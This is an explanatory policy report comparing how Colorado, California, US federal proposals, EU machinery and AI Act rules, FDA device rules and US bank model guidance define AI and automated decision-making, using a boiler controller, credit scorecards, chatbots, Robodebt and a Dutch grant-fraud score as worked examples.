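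The disclosure requirement did depend on the definition of AI itself. It covered any AI system "intended to interact with" consumers, whether or not it was high-risk, as the Security Industry Association's *Misgivings Cloud First-in-Nation Colorado AI Law* (2024) points out. If a PID controller counts as AI, the maker of a home boiler with a touchscreen might have needed to tell householders that they were interacting with an AI system. The definition is over-inclusive here, though the maker would have had to provide only a notice, not an annual assessment.

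The same duty covered a general-purpose chatbot. Its developer had few other duties unless someone used the chatbot in consequential decisions. An early version of the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) would also have put documentation duties on developers of general-purpose models, but the enacted definitions do not mention such models.

### Why Colorado replaced the law

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024 and immediately wrote to lawmakers about his reservations. According to The Colorado Sun (2024), he worried about the law's effect on innovation and about a patchwork of state laws. The Colorado Technology Association, which represented more than 300 companies, complained that the definition of AI could cover all software and that people could appeal any decision they disliked.

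In an open letter that June, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, acknowledged businesses' fear that an "overly broad definition of AI, coupled with proactive disclosure requirements" could impose prohibitive costs (State of Colorado, 2024). They promised to refine the definition "to the most high-risk systems" and align it with federal measures and other states' laws. The law already defined high-risk systems separately, so the promise partly confused its scope with the conditions that trigger its requirements.

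The definition of an AI system received much less attention in the detailed negotiations. Champoux (2024), in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, presented the industry's requests on behalf of the Colorado Technology Association and two partners. They asked for narrower definitions of "algorithmic discrimination", "high risk AI system", "consequential decision" and "substantial factor", but not for a narrower base definition of AI.

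The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) does not list the definition of AI among the group's disputes. The members, who included legislators, business representatives and consumer advocates, disagreed firmly about "substantial factor", the duty of care, the exemption for small businesses and the right to appeal. They thought they could agree on the lists of exemptions.

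Complaints about breadth continued. In August 2025 TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy think tank, warned that the law could cover "everyday, low-risk tools" and create recurring paperwork. But it again identified "consequential decisions" and "substantial factor" as the unclear terms.

Attempts to revise Colorado's AI law failed in spring 2025, and in August legislators postponed its effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Governor Polis then appointed a new working group, which proposed a replacement in March 2026. MultiState's *Colorado Moves to Scale Back Landmark AI Law Amid Industry Pushback* reports that industry groups had criticised the ban on algorithmic discrimination as too vague, and that federal efforts to override state AI laws added pressure for a deal.

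Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the 2024 law in court, and Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement (Colorado Newsline, *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*, 2026). Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

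The broad definition was therefore one of the stated reasons for revising the law, especially in 2024. The cost of the duties, the vagueness about what triggered them and the threat of federal intervention seem to have mattered more. The new law supports this view, because in one respect it covers more technology than the old one.

### Colorado's 2026 definition of ADMT

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces "artificial intelligence system" as the main term with "automated decision-making technology". This covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output, such as a score or recommendation, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. Duties arise only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. Deployers must then disclose that they use the technology, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse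 outcome, and let people correct wrong data. They must also offer human review where commercially reasonable. The bill removes the earlier requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, and the duty to disclose interactions with AI.

A boiler controller is now clearly outside the law because it processes temperatures, not personal data. A learning thermostat that records an identifiable tenant's habits is also outside it, because it only decides when to heat the flat. The law could apply only if the landlord used those records in, say, a decision about renewing the lease.

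Colorado's definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) covers fixed-rule systems that make decisions about people. Poretschkin's two credit scorecards, only one of which was clearly AI under EU law, would both be ADMT if a lender used them. So would a scorecard whose points a bank manager had made up. A person refused a loan has the same interest in an explanation in each case, so this definition fits the law's purpose better than one based on learning.

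Lawyers disagree about whether the new scope is narrower. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) concludes that the change to ADMT covers a wider range of technologies, including less sophisticated ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) calls the scope significantly narrower and suggests that ADMT excludes many technologies that don't use machine learning. However, the statute has no general learning test and mentions machine learning only in its exclusions for spreadsheets. The personal-data requirement does narrow the scope, but Goodwin's reading is stronger for tools that score or rank people.

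It is less clear how the trigger has changed. Goodwin thinks it may now be lower, because an output need only be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor. But the output must also affect the outcome, whereas a substantial factor under the 2024 law only had to be capable of altering it. The new law might therefore not cover a credit score that could have changed a loan officer's decision but did not, though the 2024 law would have. The attorney general may settle such questions by making rules.

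Most of the new law, apparently including the repeal of the 2024 law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months after the old duties were due to begin. Legislators passed the replacement before the 2024 law took effect, but read literally, the new law leaves the old text in the statute book for the second half of 2026. This probably mattered little in practice, because a federal court had ordered the attorney general not to enforce either law until it ruled on a forthcoming request from xAI.

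### Why these laws need exclusion lists

A landlord who uses a phone calculator to divide a tenant's income by the rent is processing personal data by computation to produce a number that guides a housing decision. If the number leads the landlord to refuse the tenant, it has materially influenced a consequential decision. Without an exclusion, the landlord would have to give notice and an explanation for this calculation.

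The 2026 law addresses this by excluding calculators, databases, spell-checkers and 11 other kinds of technology from the definition of ADMT. Most of these exclusions are unconditional, so the list has a real effect, unlike the 2024 one. A spreadsheet is excluded only if it requires human analysis and does not use machine learning or a large language model. A landlord's spreadsheet that rejected applicants automatically would still be covered, even if it contained only one short formula.

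Unconditional exclusions create a different problem because the law does not define "calculator" or "database". A lender could argue that a scorecard that only adds up points is a calculator. A court would probably resist that argument, since the law expressly covers scores as outputs. Still, companies with scoring products will be more tempted to claim an exclusion the more useful it is to someone like a landlord with a phone.

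California's privacy agency adopted its rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) in 2025, and businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

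This makes the definition much narrower than Colorado's. If a recruiter genuinely reconsiders a computer's ranking of applicants, Colorado's law may still apply but California's rules do not. California also lists excluded tools, including calculators and spreadsheets, provided they do not replace human decision-making. Like Colorado's 2024 list, it mostly exempts tools that the main test would already exclude.

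### How Colorado exempts a general chatbot

A general-purpose chatbot needs an exemption for a different reason. People can use it for almost anything, including decisions about other people, so its developer cannot easily keep it clear of the definition. The Colorado General Assembly excluded technology that communicates with consumers to provide information, answer questions or generate other content, on two conditions:

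- No one contracts, advertises, markets, configures or intends it for use in a consequential decision.
- An acceptable use policy prohibits the use of its output in such decisions.

A company that sells a chatbot for general use and includes the required prohibition in its terms meets both conditions, but it would not if it advertised the chatbot for screening job applicants.

The exemption is harder to apply when a landlord ignores the terms, pastes ten rental applications into the chatbot and asks it to rank them. The first condition refers to what "a person" intends rather than what the developer intends, so the landlord's purpose may be enough to end the exemption. The landlord would then be a deployer with duties to the applicants. The developer would probably have no duties, because its disclosure duties apply only to uses for which someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the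 product. If the landlord had asked only for summaries to read, another exclusion might apply.

A chatbot that loses the exemption triggers duties only if it also materially influences a consequential decision. The chatbot's capability is irrelevant to that test, so the law imposes no special duties on frontier developers. Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a separate Colorado law from 2026 on chatbots used by minors, which includes protections against sexually explicit content and suicide.

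The table applies each law to the boiler and the chatbot. The entries are interpretations of the texts, not rulings.

| Law | PID controller in a boiler | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205, replaced | arguably AI; not high-risk, but perhaps a notice to consumers | AI; notice to consumers, with further duties if a substantial factor in a consequential decision |
| Texas act | arguably AI; no practical duties | AI; developers and deployers must avoid the prohibited purposes |
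| California ADMT rules | outside | outside, unless a business lets it make a significant decision without human involvement |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | outside | exempt if both conditions hold; otherwise covered when it materially influences a consequential decision |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401 | probably not AI | AI, but the definition carries no duties |

### Broad definitions in federal pre-emption proposals

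Federal pre-emption means that national law overrides state law. A law that regulates AI can define it broadly but impose duties only when further conditions are met. A pre-emption clause usually has no such conditions, so a broader definition overrides more state rules.

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bill took its definition of AI from 15 U.S.C. 9401 but extended it. It defined an AI system as any software, hardware or tool that operated even partly using AI. It defined an automated decision system as a computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that issued a simplified output, such as a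 score, to influence or replace human decisions.

Both of Poretschkin's scorecards would fall within that wording because a computer fitted their weights to data, so Colorado could not have enforced its ADMT duties against a lender using either one. The bank manager's invented scorecard might have fallen outside the clause, because it did not come from statistics or data analysis. The state could then have required a lender to explain a decision based on the manager's guesses, but not one based on 150,000 loan records.

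The bill's exceptions included one for generally applicable laws that treated AI like other technology with comparable functions. Under that exception, a boiler safety code would presumably still have applied, even to a boiler with a learning controller. Such exceptions limit the scope of a pre-emption clause, as triggers and exclusion lists limit the scope of a regulatory law. If the exceptions are too narrow, the clause can remove ordinary consumer protection along with AI regulation.

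*Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* draws on Weiser's experience in Colorado to oppose a "broad moratorium" on state action. The Senate removed the moratorium clause by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

In December 2025, an executive order by President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked his advisers to propose legislation. In March 2026, a White House framework recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development but leave them some of their traditional powers. This proposal is narrower than the 2025 clause, as long as "AI" is also defined narrowly. Under a definition as broad as Colorado's 2024 one, fitting a credit scorecard could count as AI development.

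A software company that wants a narrow definition of AI in a Colorado consumer law may want a broad one in a federal clause that overrides state law, while a consumer group may want the reverse. Congress could avoid some of this conflict by writing a separate definition for pre-emption or by naming the kinds of state rule it wants to displace. Reusing a general definition, such as the one in 15 U.S.C. 9401, is easier, but Congress wrote that definition to organise research, where including too much did little harm.

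## How banking, machinery and medical device rules define the technology

Boiler controllers had to meet safety rules long before any legislature defined AI. Those rules depend on what a component does and how it can fail, and rarely on whether it is AI. Much of the software in hospitals and banks is regulated in a similar way. But regulators have begun to single out software that learns or generates content, and they differ considerably on which software to include.

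### Functional safety and the boiler controller

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protection systems working correctly. The main international standard, IEC 61508, dates from 1998, and related standards apply its approach to chemical plants, cars and machinery. Companies follow these standards largely because regulators tend to accept compliance as evidence of good practice.

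Suppose a PID controller keeps a factory boiler at a pressure of 10 bar by adjusting the burner. A separate device, called a trip, cuts off the fuel if the pressure reaches 12 bar. The controller fails with the burner stuck on full about once in ten years, and the company will tolerate a burst boiler no more than once in 5,000 years. The trip can then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, a probability of 0.002. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels for protection systems like this, and a failure probability between 0.001 and 0.01 corresponds to level 2.

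Engineers then check whether the hardware is reliable enough. If the trip develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 0.004 a year and technicians test it annually, a fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The probability that the trip is not working when the pressure rises is therefore about 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002, which only just meets the target. Testing every six months would halve this probability.

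The PID controller does not need most of this work because nobody relies on it to prevent a burst. Under IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, engineers can credit an ordinary control system with reducing a risk by a factor of ten at most. If the factory removed the trip and relied on the controller for protection, the controller would have to meet the same standard as the trip, even though its formula had not changed.

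Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out and its faults are usually there from the start. IEC 61508 prescribes methods for specifying, writing and testing programs, with stricter methods at higher levels. They mostly rely on someone being able to write down what a program should do and trace each requirement to the code. This suits a PID formula but not a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of fitted numbers. The 2010 edition's table of design techniques recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

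### Self-evolving safety components in EU machinery law

EU law on machinery also starts from a component's function. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' list of corrected dates. It defines a safety component as a physical or digital component, including software, that serves a safety function, reaches the market separately and endangers people if it fails. Under the definition, the machine must also be able to run without the component or with an ordinary part in its place. A light curtain, which stops a robot arm when someone breaks a beam of light, fits this description.

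Manufacturers can certify most machinery themselves, but an independent body must assess the products in Part A of the regulation's Annex I. That short list includes vehicle lifts and, as a new entry, safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machines with such a system built in. A camera system that has learned to recognise people and stops a robot arm when someone comes near could fall into this category. The maker of a light curtain can usually avoid the outside assessment by following the relevant EU standards.

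The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Read literally, the term covers only systems that keep changing after installation, which few safety engineers would allow. The category would then be nearly empty and would exclude a camera system whose maker froze its neural network before sale. A broader reading would include any behaviour that came from training. The preamble partly supports this reading, because it justifies outside assessment by features such as opacity and dependence on data, which a frozen network also has. The AI Act avoids the problem because its definition of AI makes learning after deployment optional.

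Makers of self-evolving machines must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, make sure people can correct it at any time, and have it record data on its safety-related decisions. That data must remain available for a year.

### How the Digital Omnibus moved machinery

The camera system would also have come under the AI Act's high-risk rules. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party assessment. Annex I lists those laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, but lawmakers have to write them into each sector's own law for products covered by Section B.

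The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It took effect on 27 July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. Under the amended Act, little applies to Section B products beyond the high-risk classification itself and the closing articles, many of which amend other laws.

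*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to write replacement rules by adding health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must apply from 2 August 2028, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. The AI Act's postponed duties for AI in other products begin on the same date, so the machinery requirements should not apply later than those duties unless the Commission misses its deadline.

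Until then, the Machinery Regulation's own provisions on self-evolving behaviour must suffice. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under that regulation, but that the essential health and safety requirements still apply in full. The Omnibus provides for a presumption of conformity, under which authorities treat certain products as compliant until such standards appear.

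The argument for the move was that it would avoid duplication. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that AI safety components in machinery could have faced obligations under both laws. The maker of the camera system, for example, would have had to show that it kept logs under the AI Act and recorded safety decisions under the Machinery Regulation. The overlap was limited, however, because the AI Act makes its requirements for Section A products part of the assessment already required under the sector's own law. The maker would have gone through one assessment against two sets of requirements.

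Workers could object that some protections may be lost in the transfer. The AI Act's high-risk requirements also protect fundamental rights, but the Commission's new task covers only health and safety. A camera system that watches workers to keep them safe could also record how fast they work. The AI Act treats the use of AI to manage staff as a separate high-risk use, so its rules would apply to an employer who used the recordings that way, but the requirements on the machine itself might not address this.

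### The new definition of "safety component"

The Omnibus redefined "safety component" in the AI Act. The original definition covered any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Omnibus keeps both alternatives and adds that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is "to prevent or mitigate risks" to health and safety.

Under new paragraphs in Article 6, AI systems used only for purposes such as convenience, performance optimisation or quality control are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. These paragraphs apply from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

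Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the result as a narrower test. The narrowing looks modest, though, because any system that would have qualified because its failure is dangerous still does. The amendments mainly help makers of software that interacts with a safety-related machine without affecting its safety, and a careful reader of the old text might have excluded that software anyway.

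The factory boiler is pressure equipment, which a different EU law in Section A covers. Suppose the factory installs a machine-learning program that adjusts the burner to save fuel. Because the program's purpose is performance optimisation, it is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. A fault in the program could raise the pressure, but the trip would almost always cut off the fuel before the pressure became dangerous. An engineer would take the trip into account when judging the danger, but the amended Act does not specify whether the legal assessment should do so.

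Under another of the new paragraphs, a third-party assessment no longer counts towards making a product's AI high-risk if the product needs it only because of radio interference. A household device such as a learning thermostat with a wireless connection therefore cannot become high-risk just because its radio needs inspection.

### Medical devices and intended use

In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an insulin pump, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, that runs a form of PID controller. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and every five minutes the controller adjusts the flow of insulin to bring the reading towards a target, normally 120 milligrams per decilitre, allowing for insulin already in the body. The FDA put the pump in its highest risk class, so Medtronic had to submit clinical evidence before selling it. A thermostat maker does not need FDA approval to use much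 the same formula.

Intended use separates the two products. Under US law a product is a medical device if, among other things, its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges intent from labels, advertising and other evidence. Whether the product contains AI is irrelevant to this test.

Congress removed some software from the definition in 2016, including programs for hospital administration and for encouraging a healthy lifestyle. It also removed some programs that advise doctors, as long as they do not analyse medical images or signals and the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The requirement for independent review comes closer to a test of the technology, because a doctor can check a published formula for kidney function with a calculator but can do much less to check why a neural network recommended a drug.

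Device makers normally need a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so a company that retrained its model every few months might have to go back to the agency each time. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on using this power for AI. The maker submits a plan with a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

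For a program that detects strokes on brain scans, such a plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, provided accuracy on a fixed set of test images does not fall. It could not allow the maker to turn the program into a tumour detector, because that would be a new intended use. Congress did not limit this FDA power to AI, so the maker of an insulin pump with a PID controller could also ask for a plan.

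Because the FDA relies on intended use, general-purpose models fall largely outside its rules. A chatbot does not become a medical device merely by being able to answer a question about chest pain, though it probably would if its developer advertised it for diagnosing heart attacks. A company that built the same model into a diagnostic product would need to meet the FDA's requirements for that product, but the model's original developer generally would not.

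In the EU, medical devices appear to remain in Section A, so device makers still face the requirements of both the AI Act and medical device law. The Omnibus gives them a smaller concession than it gives machinery makers. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the AI Act's high-risk requirements it will limit for Section A products because sectoral law already provides equal or better protection.

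### The 2026 bank guidance on models

Banks use the word "model" for a method of turning data into estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A bad model can lead a bank to misprice thousands of loans, so US agencies have long issued guidance on checking models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the main guidance from 2011. The new version is known as SR 26-2, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied it, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

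The 2011 guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applied "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn data into quantitative estimates. The new definition, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, requires a "complex" method and omits mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions. It also excludes two kinds of software outright:

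- simple arithmetic, such as the calculations in a spreadsheet
- deterministic rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

The bank manager's invented scorecard is therefore probably not a model, although Colorado's 2026 law would cover it. Both of Poretschkin's scorecards probably are models, because they rest on statistics. A lender could still argue that they are not, because adding up a few points is not "complex", a word the agencies do not define.

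A footnote then excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The only reason given is that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models. If a bank replaces its statistical scorecard with a language model that reads loan applications, the guidance no longer covers the model it uses, but fair-lending law still applies to its loan decisions.

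The agencies took care to leave out trivial software, but they also left out the most capable systems, which is almost the reverse of the usual complaint about definitions of AI. Because these systems are new, it is reasonable not to apply validation methods designed for regression, which compare a model's estimates with later outcomes. But novelty is a weaker reason to offer no specific guidance, since banks were already adopting the systems.

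The guidance describes good practice for the models it covers. Banks should keep an inventory, test models before use, compare estimates with outcomes and have independent experts challenge the results. They should be most thorough with models that large or important decisions depend on. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. For generative and agentic systems, banks should use their existing risk management to decide what controls are appropriate.

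The guidance is not binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argued that bankers would have to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, themselves.

By June, regulators had begun asking banks about their use of AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted more scrutiny and were urging Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies on agentic AI.

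In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the guidance, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. As of 4 December, more than seven months later, the OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026) listed no such request.

The OCC partly filled the gap on its own in November, when it published a framework (OCC, 2026) to help its examiners assess what it calls "Super Intelligence", a term from a recent executive order. The term covers AI as defined in 15 U.S.C. 9401, plus "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The framework suggests considering the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*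 (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

The OCC gives technical sophistication much less weight. It notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents, and a functional safety engineer would agree. But a purely rules-based agent may not meet the OCC's own definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401, which requires a system to form models through automated analysis.

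### What each sector's rules cover

| Rules | What determines coverage | Hand-written controller or rule | Learned component | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety standards | whether people rely on the component to prevent harm | covered if it has a safety role | covered, but the methods fit it poorly | no specific provision |
| EU Machinery Regulation | safety function, with outside assessment for certain products | covered; the maker can often assess it | covered; outside assessment if "self-evolving" | covered only as part of a machine |
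| FDA device rules | the maker's intended medical use | covered in an insulin pump | covered; the FDA can authorise planned changes in advance | outside unless intended for medical use |
| US bank guidance (SR 26-2) | complex estimates based on statistical, economic or financial theory | usually outside | covered unless generative or agentic | outside if generative or agentic |

Sectoral rules handle the PID controller better than most general definitions of AI do, because they regulate it strictly in an insulin pump and hardly at all in a home thermostat. They are much less useful for frontier models, because a company that trains one but sells no machine, medical device or banking service would generally have no duties under them, whatever the model can do.

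## The case for a broad definition with duties set by risk

Supporters of a broad definition want one general law to cover nearly all software that predicts, scores or decides, but to impose duties only on uses that could seriously harm people. Supporters include the experts behind the OECD's definition, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and a coalition of European civil society groups. *What's in a Name?* (Renda and Engler, 2023), a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, makes the fullest case.

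Renda and Engler wrote while the EU was still choosing its wording. The European Parliament leaned towards a broad definition, while the Council proposed a much narrower one, for software that infers how to complete a task instead of following step-by-step rules. Renda and Engler thought the Council's wording would leave too much out. The final Act uses similar wording, which also requires a system to infer, but its critics think it could cover a thermostat.

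### The definition as a gate

Renda and Engler reject the usual objection that a broad definition leads to over-regulation, because "falling under the definition of AI does not mean being subject to the regulation". Most duties in the draft Act applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up less than 10% of the total.

The final Act works much the same way. Paragraph 63 of the European Commission's guidelines lists three sources of duties for AI systems: the prohibited practices in Article 5, the high-risk rules under Article 6, and the transparency rules in Article 50, which cover chatbots among other things. The Commission says most AI systems will fall under none of them.

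None of the Act applies to software outside its definition, however harmful that software is. Article 5 bans scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. The ban would probably not cover a welfare office that ran such a score on hand-written rules, because recital 12 excludes systems based on those rules from the definition, though other laws might still prohibit the scoring.

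Supporters regard a definition that is too narrow as a worse mistake than one that is too broad. Lawmakers can make up for an overly broad definition by writing the duty triggers to spare harmless uses, but to fix a narrow one they have to amend the law, which Renda and Engler warned could take years.

This reasoning depends on good criteria for when duties apply. Renda and Engler concede that a badly drawn risk class could include trivial applications, and that courts in different member states might interpret it differently. They wanted the EU's AI Office to work with sectoral regulators to specify which techniques and applications are high-risk in each field and tailor the requirements accordingly. The OECD's experts leave it to individual countries to decide which uses need more attention, and give decisions about public benefits as a possible example.

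### Harm from simple software

Renda and Engler would prefer a narrow definition if machine learning alone created significant risks. But they argue that rule-based programs create comparable risks, and cite racial and gender bias in computer programs from as early as the 1970s. They accept that complex algorithms may cause such problems more often or make them harder to fix. But people who get no explanation for a decision understand it no better when it comes from a simple formula than when it comes from a neural network.

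Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm with a simple calculation. From 2015, the government compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax records gave yearly totals, so the program divided each total by 26. If the result did not match what someone had reported, the program automatically raised a debt, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains.

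A student who earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half, has an annual income of A$13,000, or an average of A$500 a fortnight. Even if the student correctly reported no earnings while on benefits, the program would have counted A$500 as unreported each fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, explains that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year, which many benefit recipients do not have.

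The scheme sent debt notices to 526,000 people. It had attracted heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop relying solely on averaged income until November 2019. In 2020 it decided to reduce all debts based on averaging to zero, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

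Dutch students who live away from home get a larger grant, and from 2012 the education agency DUO used a simple risk-scoring algorithm to look for students who were lying about their address. The score took account of a student's level of study, age and distance from the parental home, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). By 2023 officials had visited almost 27,000 students and accused nearly 10,000 of fraud, according to DutchNews' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024).

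Ethnicity was not among those three factors, but the system still discriminated indirectly against students with a non-European migration background. The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million for compensation. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), a study of the score, concludes that simple rule-based algorithms, like machine learning, can pose significant risks of discrimination.

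Robodebt and the Dutch score were both unlawful even without an AI law. Robodebt ended only after Australia's Federal Court found it unlawful, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. One could conclude that existing law was enough.

Supporters can answer that it acted far too late. Bryson (2024), in *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, observes that even "widespread and horrific automated miscarriages of justice" have been extremely difficult to challenge. Bryson praises the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, because it makes companies look for risks in advance and lets regulators check their work.

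Advance checks might not have stopped Robodebt. Information Age reports that the scheme went ahead despite knowledge that its method was illegal. Officials willing to ignore that might have ignored a risk assessment too. A requirement that a person check each debt before sending the notice would have been harder to get around.

### Rewriting software to escape the law

Suppose a company trains a decision tree, a branching series of questions, on past benefit claims. A programmer could rewrite the finished tree as 40 if-then rules and delete the original. The new program would treat every claimant as the old one did, but the company could call it a traditional rule-based system.

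Renda and Engler warn that developers could use this method to avoid a law limited to machine learning. They argue that this is easier than it may seem because a finished model often looks much like an ordinary formula or set of rules. In January 2025, the AI Act civil society coalition and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition raised the same concern about the AI Act in *Human rights and justice must be at the heart*, arguing that "regulation must focus on potential harm, not just technical methods".

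This workaround should fail under the Act, because the Commission considers how developers built a system, and these rules came from data even if a person typed them in. But an inspector who saw only the code might not be able to tell. The company's development records would show where the rules came from, but the Act requires such documentation only if the system already counts as high-risk AI.

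A company could also switch to a simpler method. Poretschkin's simpler credit scorecard ranked borrowers almost as well as the one that was clearly AI, so a lender would lose very little accuracy by choosing it. The simpler scorecard might be easier to inspect, but applicants could lose the Act's protections. The loss of accuracy would be larger in other fields, and Renda and Engler object that a narrow law would then push developers towards worse technology.

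Bryson made a related argument in a March 2022 *Wired* essay. She objected to limiting AI to "complex" machine learning or to reasoning "ordinarily understood" to be intelligent, because this could leave systems without oversight. *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, a summary by the Hertie School, where she teaches, reports that she favoured a simple, broad definition that would encourage clear, maintainable AI. If developers cannot avoid the duties by changing technique, they have a reason to choose a system that is easy to document and check. She also warned against too broad a definition.

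Evasion is still largely a prediction, since neither Renda and Engler nor the coalition names a company that has rewritten a system to avoid the law. The banks' efforts to keep logistic regression outside the Act suggest that companies do have an incentive to avoid it. But nobody can rewrite a large language model as a list of if-then rules, so the argument has little bearing on frontier models.

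### New techniques and foreign markets

Renda and Engler expect a broad definition to last longer, because it could cover future techniques that do not rely on machine learning. According to the OECD's experts, optical character recognition, which turns pictures of text into editable text, uses textbook AI methods, but the general public no longer thinks of it as AI. A law limited to what people ordinarily understand as intelligent would therefore cover less as they got used to the technology.

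Broad wording does not last indefinitely either. The OECD revised its 2019 definition after only four years, partly because of language models. That text arguably covered ChatGPT already, but the OECD evidently thought this needed clarifying.

Shared wording could also help trade, because a company could classify its product once for several markets. Renda and Engler wanted the EU to stay close to the OECD and US definitions so that other countries would be more likely to follow its law, though both doubted that this would happen.

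The benefit is limited so far because the US states that borrowed the OECD's wording left out the EU's recital on human-written rules. A company selling a boiler controller in Munich and Dallas would still need two legal analyses.

### A boiler controller and a welfare score

Imagine a law with the OECD's broad definition and the AI Act's duty triggers, and two products that might fall under it. One is the PID controller in a home boiler, which has a separate safety cut-off. The other is a formula that a welfare office uses to decide whether to suspend benefits:

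score = 3 × late forms + 2 × changes of address + 4 if self-employed

The office suspends payments at 10 points or more. A self-employed claimant with two late forms and one change of address scores 6 + 2 + 4 = 12 and has their payments suspended. An official chose the points, so the formula was not learned from data.

Both products meet the definition because they put inputs through a formula to produce an output that affects the world. But the boiler controller triggers none of the three sets of duties in paragraph 63. It does nothing that Article 5 prohibits, and it does not converse with anyone or generate content. It is not a safety component, because its purpose is to keep the house comfortable and the cut-off prevents a dangerous failure. Without the cut-off, the controller could become high-risk, because a fault in it might endanger someone.

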